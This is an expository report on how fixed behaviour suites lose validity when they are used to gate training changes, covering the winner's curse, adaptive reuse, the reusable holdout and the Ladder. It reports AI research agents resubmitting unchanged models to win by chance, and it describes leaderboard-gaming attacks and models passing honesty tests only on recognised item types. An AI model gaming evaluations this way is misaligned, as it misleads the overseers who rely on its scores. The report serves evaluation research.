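# Benchmark-Gated Training Changes and the Validity of Fixed Test Suites for Audit

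## How a test suite comes to decide which training changes are kept

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns its behaviour through training. Before a release, its developers repeatedly change the text it trains on, the objective that training optimises and many other settings. Each change that produces a new candidate model is a *training change*. To find out whether a change helped, developers run the candidate on a fixed set of test questions, called a benchmark, and compare scores. A *behaviour suite* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, named after a behaviour such as honesty or refusal of harmful requests. A *gate* is a rule that keeps or rejects a training change based on the candidate's score on a suite.

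A developer may use the same honesty suite dozens or hundreds of times to decide which versions of a model to keep. After that, it is unclear whether a score of 95% still measures honesty, though a regulator or a customer may take it as evidence that the model is honest.

### The selection cycle

Someone proposes a change, such as a new batch of dialogues or a different penalty in the objective. They train a candidate with it, often a small model or a short run, because full training is expensive. They score the candidate on the suite and keep the change if the score clears the gate. Then they use the results so far to decide what to try next.

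The last step makes this a cycle, because earlier scores guide later proposals. This practice is called *hill-climbing*, and each round carries a little more information about the suite into the model's design. If a team instead wrote down fifty changes in advance, tested each one and kept the best, the suite would affect only the final choice.

Developers routinely use test results to decide which training changes to keep. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing sources of training data in repeated small runs. Each run drew half its data from the mixture used for the previous large model and half from the source being tested, and the results informed the large runs. *MM-DataLoop* (2026) revised, over more than thirty rounds, the data recipe for a model that handles text and images, measuring progress by the mean of five benchmarks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*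 (2025), OpenAI says its staff often test many minor adjustments to training independently, then combine them into one updated model and evaluate that model for launch.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe the whole loop with AI agents doing the research. An agent reads a briefing and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, writes a proposal, trains the target model for about thirty minutes on one processor, and sends the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator's scores are added to the leaderboard, and the agent starts its next proposal. One search produces roughly 150 scored methods, which would take a human team far longer.

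### What a suite contains

A suite has items, a scorer and a rule for combining results into one number. The deception suite that Chen and colleagues used comes from MASK, a public honesty benchmark. One proposal in their study illustrates the kind of item involved with a small model that answers Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia, but may answer differently when offered a $200 tip for saying what the user wants to hear. MASK counts an answer as a lie when the model, under pressure, contradicts the belief it stated in neutral conditions. A model that sincerely believed the capital was Sydney could therefore say so and pass.

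Some scorers apply a rule, such as a text match. Others hand a free-form answer to a second language model for grading, or grade the transcript of a whole conversation. The suites in this study each combine three to five benchmarks of around 200 items on average, and the combining rule does more work than one might expect. For each benchmark Chen and colleagues compute the *headroom closed*, the share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score that a change removes:

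$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

On RAGTruth, a test of whether answers stick to a source document, one target model started at 0.577. A candidate scoring 0.70 would close 0.123 of the 0.423 gap to a perfect score, or 29%. The suite's score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of their product for n benchmarks. A candidate that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 17%, compared with 34% under an ordinary average. If a candidate fails to improve on even one benchmark, it gets zero. A different candidate might win if the fractions were combined differently, even if all the candidates' answers stayed the same.

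### Thresholds, rankings and hill-climbing

A *pass threshold* separates acceptable candidates from unacceptable ones and treats all those above it alike. A *ranking* puts candidates in order without a cutoff. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model card, which is the summary document that accompanies a release, contains both. It states that the model met the required launch thresholds for child safety, and it gives the automated content-safety results only as changes from the previous model, so readers can see whether the new model improved but can't see its actual scores.

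The larger the drop in score a gate allows, the weaker a pass is as evidence that a model has kept its abilities. Chen and colleagues reject any candidate whose 95% confidence interval on a general-ability test lies entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 to 300 items per test, the gate catches only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten of their main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every winning method passed. They write that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

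A ranking has a different weakness, which is that it always produces a winner, even when the top scores are nearly equal. The best recipe in *MM-DataLoop* scored 63.04, and two others based on quite different ideas scored within 0.09 points of it. It is reasonable to choose the top recipe if only one can be used, but the gap is too small to conclude that the idea behind it is better.

Hill-climbing is repeated ranking in which each round's scores guide the next changes. It puts the most pressure on a test suite because the search continues for as long as the score can rise. A threshold in principle relieves that pressure once a candidate passes, but a team that keeps adjusting and retesting until something passes is also selecting by score.

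### Contamination and selection

Most public argument about whether to trust benchmarks concerns contamination, meaning that test items were in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found evidence of it by letting four publicly available models keep writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced other items from the same tests, including 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark along with their reference solutions, and in one case a typing error from the original. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first of the four to last.

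Training on material that resembles the test is a separate practice, which the same paper calls benchmaxxing. A developer writes similar examples or tunes the model to the expected answer format, without using the test items themselves. The usual sign is a score that drops when the tasks are altered. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, for example, solved 83.8% of 89 coding tasks in their original form and 68.0% after modification. Such a drop can have other causes. The altered tasks may be harder, and the same model also showed signs of having learned hidden test rules.

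Selecting among candidates by score is a third way for a test suite to influence training, and it is the main subject here. It can happen without any test item being leaked or imitated, because the developer only needs to see the scores and act on them. In *How code helps different tasks?* (2026), the researchers chose which categories of programming data to train on partly by looking at earlier results on eleven test configurations. They then fixed the recipes, trained new models and tested them on the same eleven configurations. They acknowledge that fixing a recipe before training does not make the evaluation independent of the scores used to choose it.

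*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) restates the textbook remedy, which is to divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing among models, and a test set used once, at the end. The paper therefore distinguishes "overlap leakage", where test data enters training, from "multi-test leakage", where repeated evaluation on the same data drives the choice of model. By that standard, a behaviour suite used as a gate is validation data, even if it is called a test suite.

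*Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that people trying to improve on a popular benchmark will gradually settle on techniques that suit it, and that the effect resembles contamination even if everyone behaves well. This is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues write that their agents cannot overfit a benchmark because they never see test examples. That rules out memorising the items, but selecting changes by their scores can still cause overfitting. Chen and colleagues in effect concede this elsewhere, when they say their best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy ones. Some of the agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score by chance.

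### The three parts of a score

Suppose a candidate scores 72 on an honesty suite where the starting model scored 60. The gain of 12 points can come from three places:

$$\text{observed gain} = \text{gain in target property} + \text{suite-specific gain} + \text{sampling noise}$$

The *target property* is the behaviour in real use that the suite is meant to measure, here honesty with users. *Suite-specific gain* is improvement that repeats on new items of the same kind but does not carry over to other tests of the property. For example, a model might learn to answer honestly whenever a question comes with a bribe but still give misleading answers in a sales conversation. *Sampling noise* is the variation in scores that comes from which items were drawn and from random differences between runs. With 200 pass-or-fail items and a true pass rate of 60%, the standard error from the draw of items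 alone is about 3.5 points. Running the same model again on the same items would not reveal this error, because the items that happened to favour the model would still be in the suite.

Two further tests help separate the 12-point gain into noise, suite-specific improvement and real improvement in honesty. The first uses *fresh items*, made by the same procedure as the old ones but never used for selection. If the candidate scores 69 on them and the starting model still scores 60, about 3 of the 12 points were noise. The second uses a *held-out suite*, a different test of honesty that played no part in the selection. If the candidate gains only 4 points there, roughly 5 points were specific to the original suite, and the remaining 4 are the best available estimate of a real gain in honesty. These figures are invented, and the subtraction is crude because a point on one suite is not worth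 the same as a point on another and the held-out suite has its own noise and quirks. But a developer who has only the 12-point total cannot estimate the parts at all.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, make a similar division by asking what a person must assume to draw a conclusion from a score. To infer how a model would do on an endless supply of similar items, it is enough that the items are independent of the model, that they are drawn at random from one population and that there are plenty of them. Hill-climbing breaks the independence. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the inference can survive some dependence, but the margin of error widens, so the tester needs more items for the same confidence. Inferring performance on other tests requires evidence that results hold across those tests. Inferring the property itself requires an argument, largely conceptual,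 that the items represent it and that the scorer rewards the right thing.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow a tradition in educational testing that attaches validity to an interpretation or use of a score rather than to the test. On that view, the same score can be good evidence for one purpose and poor evidence for another. A suite can also lose validity even if its items stay the same, because developers have already used its scores to select the models it tests.

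### Who relies on the score

The developer uses the score to decide which training changes to keep. For this purpose, the better change only has to score higher more often than not, since a bad choice wastes one round and the next round may correct it. Comparisons between models also tend to hold up better than absolute scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that model rankings on ImageNet, a long-serving test of image recognition, carry over to other image tests far more reliably than absolute scores do. A developer can therefore be right to keep using a suite whose absolute scores are no longer trustworthy.

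An external auditor, a certifying body that relies on the audit, and a buyer who relies on the certificate are in a different position. They need to know how one particular model will behave in use, and they can't determine that just from knowing it outscored the other candidates. Because the model was selected for its score, that score is also the most likely of all the candidates' scores to be too high. If they misjudge the model, the mistake affects a system already in use.

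Test scores can be good enough to justify keeping each training change but provide too little information about the model that combines them, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. Each change had looked beneficial individually, the behaviour tests had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, so this was not a case of a sycophancy suite becoming less informative through repeated use.

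Some developers use separate tests to guide training and to inform release decisions. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart et al., 2024) describes this practice at Google DeepMind. *Development evaluations* guide the model team from one version to the next, while *assurance evaluations* use prompts the team cannot see and inform the decision to release. The team still receives high-level findings from the assurance tests, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). This arrangement keeps the prompts out of training and greatly reduces the tests' influence on which changes are kept, but does not eliminate it. If the team acts on a finding and the same hidden prompts then score the next candidate, the assurance tests also begin to shape which changes are kept, though more slowly.

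This kind of assurance also stays inside the company. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), written with American defence purchasing in mind, holds that a developer's own assessment should not replace verification by a separate evaluator. Outsiders often have little information to verify with. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) observes that developers currently publish the model and the score, although the score also depends on factors such as the testing software, the effort put into getting good answers and any overlap with the training data. Even that list omits the number of candidates the developer had already scored on the same items.

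## The statistics of choosing the best score

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, even if every score was measured fairly. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Part of the top candidate's lead probably comes from luck with the particular items in the suite, and that luck does not carry over to new items.

### How far the winner's score overshoots

Take a suite of 200 pass-or-fail items and suppose that a developer scores 150 candidates on it. Suppose also that the candidates are equally good, so that each would pass 70% of an endless supply of similar items. The standard error of each score is

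$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

or about 3.2 points. Roughly 95% of the scores will fall between 64 and 76, and the developer keeps the highest.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected inflation in the winner's score is the standard error multiplied by $\kappa_k$, the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 150 draws, $\kappa_k$ is about 2.65, so the expected inflation is 8.6 points. The winner's expected score is therefore 78.6 on the suite and 70 on fresh items.

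Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates because $\kappa$ does. Ten candidates already inflate the best score by 5 points, and a thousand inflate it by 10.5. Inflation is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so using 800 items instead of 200 would halve it to 4.3 points.

Independent errors are a pessimistic assumption, since all the candidates answer the same items. An easy draw of items raises everybody's score and helps no candidate beat another. If the errors of any two candidates correlate at $\rho$, only the unshared part of the error affects who wins:

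$$\text{expected inflation} = \kappa_k \times \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.8, the inflation falls from 8.6 points to about 3.8. The shared error remains and can easily move all 150 scores by 3 points in the same direction. A developer who compares a candidate with the starting model can mostly ignore this error because it also moves the starting model's score, but an auditor who reads the absolute score can't ignore it.

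The figure of 0.8 is an assumption, and the true correlation depends on how the suite combines its parts. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured it for five fine-tuned versions of one small language model. The versions' results correlated at 0.90 when pooled over all items. But the versions would be ranked by the plain average of two tests, one with 14,042 items and one with 1,319, and that average correlated at only 0.46. The small test supplied 91% of the sampling variance, and the versions differed more on it. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects within the large test, instead of single items, as the random unit. In the example of 150 candidates, the inflation would be 6.3 points at a correlation of 0.46 and 2.4 points at 0.92.

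Under some rules for combining benchmark scores, luck on a few items can change the combined score a lot. Under the geometric mean that Chen and colleagues use, a candidate that closes 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three benchmarks scores almost 22%, compared with 17% if it closes only 2% on the third. On a 200-item benchmark with a starting score of 0.577, the difference between closing 2% and 4% of the gap is fewer than two items.

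Real candidates are not equally good, of course, and true differences reduce the inflation. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and $e$ the standard deviation of the unshared error in their scores. Then

$$\text{expected inflation} = \kappa_k \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

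With 150 candidates and a correlation of 0.8, $e$ is about 1.4 points. If the candidates' true quality varies by the same amount, the winner scores about 5.4 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead is real. So picking the top scorer does work for finding better candidates, but a developer who trusts the score will think the lead is twice its true size.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks whose leaderboard then listed 173 models. They repeatedly drew 268 of the tasks at random, with replacement, and recorded how far the top model's score on each draw exceeded the same model's score on the full set. Scaled to 500 tasks, the average excess was 0.9 points, so the corrected score for the two leaders, tied at 79.2%, is about 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in this leaderboard's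 top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

These corrections are mostly smaller than the inflation in the worked example, partly because many models on a public leaderboard are too weak to win by luck. They also cover only the choice among published entries. If a developer used the same tasks to pick its entry from a hundred private candidates, that choice adds further inflation.

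Outsiders rarely know how many candidates a developer tested privately. Yang and Chen therefore assume a minimum correlation among the candidates and calculate how many there could have been before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. In their scenarios, choosing the best of 27 correlated candidates requires the same statistical threshold as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. Their guarantee assumes that the developer settled on the set of candidates without using feedback from the benchmark. Hill-climbing uses that feedback, so it requires a different calculation.

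### When earlier scores guide later candidates

The case without feedback is the easier one. Suppose a developer writes down $k$ candidates before anyone draws the $n$ test items. For a single candidate, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its score being wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $k$ candidates, the chance that at least one score is that wrong is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this chance to $\delta$ and solving for the error gives

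$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

which is of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. The logarithm makes this a generous bound for the developer. Testing 15,000 candidates instead of 150 raises the guaranteed error by only about a quarter.

*Adaptive reuse* means testing again on the same items after earlier results have influenced what the developer tests. Hoeffding's inequality requires a candidate that doesn't depend on the items, but a candidate designed using earlier scores does, because the items determined those scores. Hardt and Recht (2021) show in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that the error can then reach order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so a hundred times as many candidates can mean up to ten times the error. They also prove that the error is at most of order $\sqrt{k \log n / n}$, which is not much larger.

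*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine learning competitions, proves that the error can get this large by describing an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. For example, a test might have 200 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and the attacker might learn only the total score of each answer sheet.

1. The attacker fills in 150 answer sheets by flipping coins, submits them all and notes the scores.
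2. The attacker throws away every sheet that scored 50% or less.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer among the remaining sheets, and submits the result as a final sheet.

Each remaining sheet agrees with the hidden answers more often than chance, by about 3 points on average. On any one question, each of the seventy or so remaining sheets is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and a majority vote amplifies this advantage. The final sheet would score about 69% on average, whereas the best single sheet of the 150 would score about 59%. On new questions both would average 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives a short program that also reverses the answers on the low-scoring sheets instead of discarding them, which would raise the score to about 75%.

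Blum and Hardt ran the attack in a simulation of Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. They used 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score, and reported scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did. The public score of the final submission improved steadily with the number of attempts, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

A team that keeps every training change that scores above the baseline, and then combines them into one model, follows the same three steps with training changes in place of coin flips. OpenAI describes a similar process for building its updates. The combined model's score could rise even if every change were worthless. It is hard to say by how much, because a model trained with twenty changes does not take a majority vote among them on each item.

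Ordinary hill-climbing seems to do much less damage than the attack. Hu and Tang measured the damage from hill-climbing in loops where a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of items. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 items not used for selection. The final score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points higher than the score on the 600 items when there were 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. In one setting with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy did not improve.

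For comparison, the best score among 80 equally good candidates with independent errors and a true pass rate of 70% would be about 28 points too high on 16 items and about 7 points too high on 256. Inflation in the loops stayed below both figures, even though they reused the items in every round. One reason is that the rewrites shared much of their error and most were worse than what they would have replaced. Hu and Tang suggest another, which they call lock-in. Once a lucky candidate is in place, later candidates have to beat its inflated score on the same items, and few do. This would slow the growth of the inflation but might also cause real improvements to be rejected, though they did not isolate the mechanism. Hardt and Recht report that image benchmarks reused by researchers for years have also remained far more reliable than they would in the worst case.

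The worst case still matters to anyone who needs a guarantee. An auditor usually can't tell from the outside whether a search resembled these loops or the attack, and an automated search can try far more than 80 candidates.

### How many items a guarantee takes

Suppose a developer wants to test 150 candidates and be 95% sure that all 150 scores are within 3 points of their true values. The number of items the developer needs depends on how much they learn from each test. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, derive formulas for the main cases.

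If the developer chooses all the candidates in advance, the formula is the earlier bound solved for $n$:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln(300/0.05)}{2 \times 0.03^2} \approx 4{,}800$$

If the developer adapts but sees only "pass" or "fail" after each test, the trick is to count every candidate that the developer could possibly have submitted. There is one possible first candidate. There are two possible second candidates, one for each result of the first test, then four possible third candidates, and so on. Together they form a branching tree with roughly $2^{k+1}$ entries. In principle someone could have written down the whole tree before drawing the items, as long as the developer's choices depend on nothing in the suite except the results. So the formula for candidates chosen in advance applies to the whole tree:

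$$n \geq \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx 60{,}000$$

The number of possible candidates is astronomical, but it enters through its logarithm, so the requirement grows in proportion to $k$ and not exponentially.

A developer could also use a new set of items for every test. Each set then needs about 4,800 items, and the total is

$$n_{\text{total}} \geq \frac{k \ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx 725{,}000$$

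The tree argument also works when each test can return $m$ different answers. The tree then has $m$ branches at every step, so $k \ln 2$ becomes $k \ln m$ and the other term changes slightly. The table shows the results for the same 150 tests.

| What the developer learns from each test | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all 150 tests are over | 4,800 |
| Pass or fail | 60,000 |
| One of five grades | 136,000 |
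| The score, rounded to a whole percentage point | 387,000 |
| The exact score | about 1,170,000 |
| Anything at all, but with fresh items for every test | 725,000 in total |

With exact scores, this argument requires more items than using fresh ones every time, so reuse no longer saves any items. None of the rows with reused items covers a developer who reads the suite's questions and the model's failed answers, which reveal much more than a score does.

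The total cost also depends on the number of graded answers. Every candidate has to answer every item in a reused suite, so 150 candidates on 60,000 items means 9 million graded answers. Fresh items for each test would need 725,000 in all. Fresh items therefore cost less overall when a program can generate them cheaply and running the model is the main expense.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that applies such formulas for software teams that test a new model every day. From experience with users, Renggli and colleagues consider it practical to use 30,000 to 60,000 labelled examples for 32 tests, because a few engineers can label that many in a day at two seconds each. A behaviour suite whose items are long conversations might have only 200 items, a typical size for the benchmarks that Chen and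 colleagues used. At that size, the formulas guarantee only that every score is within about 15 points of the truth if 150 candidates are chosen in advance, and they guarantee nothing if the developer sees exact scores and adapts to them.

These formulas assume the worst case, so a tester who knows more about the models can use fewer examples. If a new model gives the same answers as the old one on at least 90% of items, the difference between their scores varies much less than either score. Renggli and colleagues use this to cut the required number of examples about tenfold. For 32 adaptive tests with an error of one point and 99.99% confidence, 67,000 examples are enough. The reduction applies to the comparison between two models, which is what a developer needs, but not to the absolute score.

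### Limiting the feedback

As the table suggests, one remedy is to limit how much the developer learns from each test. Statisticians have designed several procedures that do this and still return useful information.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced the *reusable holdout*. It needs two sets of items from the same source, one that the developer can use in any way and one that is locked away. To check a result, the developer submits it to a program that compares its scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program only confirms the open-set score. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the locked-set score with random noise added.

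Suppose a candidate scores 78 on the open items and 77 on the locked ones. The developer hears that 78 is about right and learns almost nothing about the locked items. If the locked score were 71 instead, the developer might hear 72 and would know that much of the gain came from luck with the open items.

To hide the influence of any single item, Dwork and colleagues set the noise so that replacing one locked item would barely change the probabilities of the program's answers, a property known as differential privacy. A search that relies on such answers cannot adapt to the quirks of particular items. The locked set can then support a number of checks that grows exponentially with its size, provided that the developer's results fail the comparison only a limited number of times. That limit grows at most with the square of the number of items. The method requires a second set of items and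 an independent party or program to guard it, and it gives less precise answers.

The *Ladder*, by Blum and Hardt, is simpler and has no noise. It reports only the best score so far, and changes it only for a clear improvement. The organiser picks a step size, say 2 points. For each new candidate the program does the following:

1. It computes the candidate's score on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the best reported score by more than the step size, it rounds the new score to a multiple of the step size and reports it as the new best.
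3. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

If the best score so far is 70, candidates that score 55 and 71.4 both get the answer "70", while one that scores 74.3 gets "74". Scores can't exceed 100, so with steps of 2 points the reported best can rise only about 50 times, however many candidates the developer submits. This removes most branches from the tree of possible candidates. Blum and Hardt prove that the reported best score stays within order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true best whatever strategy the developer follows, so the error bound again depends on the number of candidates, $k$, only through a logarithm.

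Because the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, halving it takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times for candidates chosen in advance. For 150 tests, an error of 3 points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.4 million items, far more than plain pass-or-fail feedback does. The proof is useful only when the number of submissions is enormous.

In practice the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. In the simulated attack with 4,000 labels, a version that sets its own step size kept the bias within the range expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also rescored 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, so the coarser feedback would have affected the participants little, although that competition had little overfitting anyway.

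The Ladder has known weaknesses. It assumes one stream of submissions, and the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). Several teams in one company would have the same effect if each had its own Ladder on the same suite and they shared what they learned. The original attack soon stalls against the Ladder because random answer sheets stop setting records. But Hardt found that an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy items can hold a few back and release them gradually, so that each new sheet counts as an improvement and earns feedback.

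Hardt responds by adding noise to the Ladder as well, which improves the guaranteed error to roughly the order of $n^{-0.4}$. In his simulations, the attack became mostly harmless once the added noise was about three times as large as the sampling noise in a random submission's score. That is 1.5 points with 10,000 items but more than 10 points with 200, which would hide nearly any improvement a developer might hope to find and makes this protection impractical for small suites.

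A variant of pass-or-fail feedback, proposed by Renggli and colleagues, suits a gate with a high bar. The developer keeps testing on the same items until a candidate passes, and then the testers replace the items. Until that pass, every answer is "fail", so the tree has only one path. Each set therefore needs only as many items as it would for candidates chosen in advance, about 4,800 in the running example. Because each pass requires a new set, the scheme uses fewer items than a single set of 60,000 only if there are no more than about ten passes. The developers can use the old items for practice.

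These schemes try to keep every score in a long search accurate, but an auditor usually needs only one accurate score, for the final model. By the same cautious formula, measuring that score to within 3 points at 95% confidence takes about 2,050 fresh items, no matter how many candidates came before. Even a small fresh set helps. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, and the typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as many reported gains. The auditor also has to use the fresh items only once. If the developer sees the result, revises the model and comes back for another test, the same items are no longer fresh.

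Choosing among several finalists can also bias the final score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this situation called SIREN, which freezes the shortlist and takes a pool of items that the search never touched. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, uses one part to decide how much weight each finalist gets and the other to score them, and averages the results. This gives an estimate, with a valid margin of error, of how well the shortlist does under a rule for choosing from it, rather than a score for one particular model. In the main experiments, a finalist that scores 80% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 70%, so the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A buyer who will receive one of those models needs that model's own score on fresh items.

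### What the guarantees are about

Every formula in this section concerns the gap between a model's score on a particular set of items and the score it would get on unlimited items from the same source. This gap is the sampling noise in the three-part division of a gain. The reusable holdout, the Ladder and fresh items all control this noise, but none of them reduces the suite-specific gain.

Suppose a company had a million honesty items, each offering the model a bribe to lie, and ran its whole search through a flawless reusable holdout. The final score would be an excellent estimate of how often the model lies when offered a bribe. The score would be just as accurate if the search had favoured models that recognise bribes and behave well only then, and fresh items of the same kind would confirm it. Adding more items would only make the wrong conclusion, that such a model is honest in general,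 look more certain.

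## When a rising score stops tracking the property

Goodhart's law is the usual name for cases where people act on a measure until it no longer tracks what they care about. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone tries to use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) attributes the later, popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. Neither version explains how acting on a measure makes it stop tracking what people care about.

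*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can occur in a company that gates training changes on an honesty suite. In the *regressional* case, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so the suite's quirks partly determine which candidate wins. In the *extremal* case, the search may reach unusual models for which the old link between score and honesty breaks down. In the *causal* case, a team may train on the format of the suite's questions, which can raise the score without changing honesty. In the *adversarial* case, a supplier who knows that certification depends on a published suite may build a model around it, which is one reason to keep suites hidden. The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate and the only one Manheim and Garrabrant regard as unavoidable, since no suite matches its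 property exactly.

### Where the winner's lead comes from

Let each candidate's score $S$ be the sum of its true honesty $P$, an effect $Q$ specific to the suite, and sampling noise $N$. Assume the three parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 3 and 1, so that one unit is the standard deviation of true honesty among the candidates. The score has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The highest-scoring of 150 candidates will on average be about 2.65 standard deviations, or 5.9 units, above the mean.

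Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for dividing up such a lead. With all averages set to zero, a candidate that scores $s$ has an expected honesty of

$$E[P \mid S=s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)+\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

Each part therefore contributes to the lead in proportion to its variance. About 1.2 of the 5.9 units come from honesty, 3.6 from effects specific to the suite and 1.2 from noise. A developer who could observe honesty directly and pick the most honest candidate would gain 2.65 units of honesty.

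Retesting on new items of the same kind removes only the part of the winner's lead that came from noise. The expected lead falls from 5.9 to 4.7 units, and the developer could truthfully report that 80% of the gain held up. But only a quarter of the remaining lead reflects a difference in honesty, so on a held-out suite with unrelated quirks the expected lead would be 1.2 units.

The variances are invented, but the model is useful for comparing remedies. Each suite in the table has the same variances as above. "Shared quirks" means that a third of the suite-specific variance is common to all four suites, perhaps because the same language model grades them all.

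| Selection method | Lead in score | Part that is honesty |
|---|---|---|
| One suite, 150 candidates | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| One suite with four times as many items | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| One suite, 15,000 candidates | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Average of four suites with unrelated quirks | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Average of four suites with shared quirks | 4.4 | 1.6 |

Writing four times as many items for the same suite hardly helps, because noise was not the main problem. Spreading the same number of items over four different suites gives a larger gain in honesty and a smaller, more accurate lead in score. It also does slightly better than a search a hundred times as large. Chen and colleagues, whose study Anthropic published, similarly select on several benchmarks with distinct sources and framings, so that a method can't win by overfitting one of them. The last row shows that quirks the suites have in common don't average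 out. A held-out suite with the same grader wouldn't expose them.

Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, gives a way to estimate how much such overlap inflates the reported score. If the score used for selection has correlation $\rho$ with the errors in the reported score, the winner's reported score will be too high by $\rho \times \kappa_k$ standard errors. With a correlation of 0.3 and 150 candidates, that is about 0.8 standard errors. Biau derives this for sampling errors, but the algebra is the same for shared quirks.

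Repeating the whole search is a poor way to check the highest score. In one of Biau's examples, an analyst picks the highest of 2,981 estimates of the same quantity, each based on 100 observations. A single estimate chosen in advance would be right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate is about 0.35 too high on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.033 between repetitions. Two teams that each collected new data and repeated the search would therefore report almost the same wrong number, even though they would almost certainly have picked different candidates. An auditor might mistake the agreement between their scores for confirmation.

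### How an unchanged suite loses its meaning

A suite may be much better than the one in the example and still become uninformative, with no leaked items and no change to its questions. Let honesty again have a variance of 1, and let the suite-specific effect and the noise have variances of only 0.25 each. The correlation between score and honesty among the candidates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1+0.25+0.25}} \approx 0.82$$

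Now imagine that several rounds of development have weeded out the recipes that produce dishonest models. The remaining candidates are all fairly honest, and the variance of honesty among them is 0.1. If the other two variances stay the same, the correlation falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.25+0.25}} \approx 0.41$$

Choosing the best of 150 candidates used to raise honesty by about 2.2 units and would now raise it by about 0.3. The winner's lead in score shrinks much less, from 3.2 to 2.1 units, so the leaderboard still seems to show progress. The correlation of 0.82 from an early validation study would no longer hold for the developer's current candidates.

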